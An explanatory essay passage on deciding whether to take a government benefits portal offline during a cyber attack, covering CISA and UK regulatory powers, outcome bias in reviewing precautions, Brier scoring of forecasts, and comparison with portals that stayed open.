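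CISA still has this power, but its recent orders have mostly required repairs. In Emergency Directive 26-03, issued in 2026 over flaws in Cisco networking equipment, CISA told agencies to list their devices, collect evidence, patch, and rebuild anything an attacker had fully controlled, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* (2026). The directive covered systems that outside companies hosted for agencies. CISA could only urge everyone else to follow it, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems*. DiMolfetta's *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026) reports that CISA set its October deadline for the PHP flaws while the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

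Even an order may carry weak penalties. Another 2026 directive, on replacing devices that their makers no longer support, imposes no direct fines or legal sanctions. Jacobs reports in *CISA is ordering US federal agencies to remove outdated routers and firewalls* that CISA and the White House budget office track agencies' progress and publish it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives advice and has no general power to order an organisation offline. When it told website owners to "consider" disconnecting over the PHP flaws, the owners were free to decide. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in 2025, would let ministers direct operators of essential services to act against threats to national security. Parliament had not yet passed it when the DWP was attacked. In Canada, the chief information officer can order a department to disconnect a system.

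Advice leaves the decision to the owner, who knows her users and can weigh the harm to them. An order makes sense when much of the loss would fall on others. Suppose closing the portal costs 0.4 million euros and prevents an expected loss of 0.3 million there, so the owner declines the advice. If an intruder could use the portal to reach other departments, and closing it would prevent another 0.3 million in losses to them, the government as a whole should want it closed. But an order also binds an agency that could have protected its users at lower cost.

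### When nothing happens

Suppose the owner closes the portal for a day, the engineers find no intruder, and nothing is missing. As with Canada's recruitment portal, she can't tell whether the closure stopped an attack or no attack was coming.

To simplify, assume that only a hostile operator would do visible damage, in 60 per cent of cases if the portal is open and 10 per cent if it is closed. A day without visible damage would then lower the probability of a hostile operator from 20 to 9 per cent if the portal was open, but only to 18 per cent if it was closed. By closing the portal, she therefore lost most of the evidence about whether closing it was necessary.

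People reviewing the decision will still be tempted to judge it by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied this tendency, called outcome bias, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In five studies, they gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions or gambles for money that other people had made under uncertainty, along with the outcomes. In one description, a doctor goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, although 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. The patient recovers in one version and dies in another.

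The doctor knew the same things in both versions. Across the studies, when the outcome was good, the students still rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, or were more willing to let that person decide for them. In the gambles, they also judged a choice to be better when the rejected option had turned out badly. Those who were asked said outcomes should not affect their ratings.

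Those last two results put anyone who orders a precaution at a disadvantage when the decision is reviewed. Nobody sees what would have happened without the closure, so a reviewer sees the losses it caused but not any harm it prevented. An owner who took a foolish risk and was lucky will look better than one who ordered the closure.

One remedy is to give reviewers the written record without the result and ask what they would have done. This can show whether the decision followed from the estimates, but not whether the estimates were accurate. A reviewer who never looks at results won't discover, for example, that read-only mode stops less than everyone assumed. The size of the bias in a real review is uncertain, because students judging brief written cases may differ from professional auditors.

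British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has asked the DWP for an expert-led review and ordered a rapid assessment of defences across government, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). If the reviewers look only at how the attackers approached the systems, they will not assess whether closing everything at nine that evening was sound.

### Scoring many forecasts

One result says little about a forecaster, but many results can show whether her probabilities deserve trust. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score for this in 1950. In its common form, it is the average squared difference between the forecast probability, p, and the result, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

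Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose the portal's owner and two colleagues each estimated the probability that a hostile operator was behind each of five alerts, and investigators later found the cause of every alert.

| Alert | Hostile operator? | Owner | Cautious colleague | Confident colleague |
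|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | No | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | No | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.068 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The confident colleague was exactly right four times out of five but has the worst score because he was completely wrong once. Forecasters also get a better expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the owner believes the chance is 20 per cent and says so, her expected score is 0.16. If she says zero to sound decisive, it rises to 0.20, which is worse.

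Five alerts are far too few to rank anyone. She also can't score an alert whose cause nobody finds. If those alerts are mostly skilful attacks, her score will look better than it should.

The Brier score also barely distinguishes between forecasters when events are rare. If a hostile operator comes on 2 per cent of mornings, a forecaster who says 2 per cent every morning scores 0.0196, and one who always says zero scores 0.0200, even though the second would never restrict anything. The score doesn't include the harm from a closure or a theft either, so a forecaster with an excellent record may still choose badly between going offline and read-only mode.

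### Comparison with those who stayed open

The closest substitute for observing the rejected option is evidence from similar organisations that took it. Suppose 100 other benefits portals received the same probing and stayed open, and three suffered break-ins costing 5 million euros each. Their average loss was 150,000 euros, well below the 0.4 million that a day's closure costs. This is only weak evidence that closing wasn't worthwhile. With so few break-ins, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, and a closure that prevented every break-in would break even at 8 per cent.

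The portals that stayed open may also have been safer to begin with. Their owners may have seen weaker signs or already fixed the flaw. Some of their break-ins may not have been discovered yet. If attackers moved from closed portals to open ones, the break-in rate among the open ones would overstate the risk that a closed portal had avoided.

The comparison works best when everyone faces the same threat at once, as with the PHP flaws. It would be of little use to the DWP. The day after the shutdown, the prime minister's office said there was no evidence that a malicious actor had targeted other departments. If they were not targeted, their safety is not evidence of what would have happened to the DWP's systems had they stayed online.

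An owner can collect some of the missing evidence by replacing the closed portal with a decoy. The decoy's logs would show whether the probing continued and which pages it targeted, but not whether the intruder would have got into the real portal. An intruder who noticed the switch might also have left without trying to get in.
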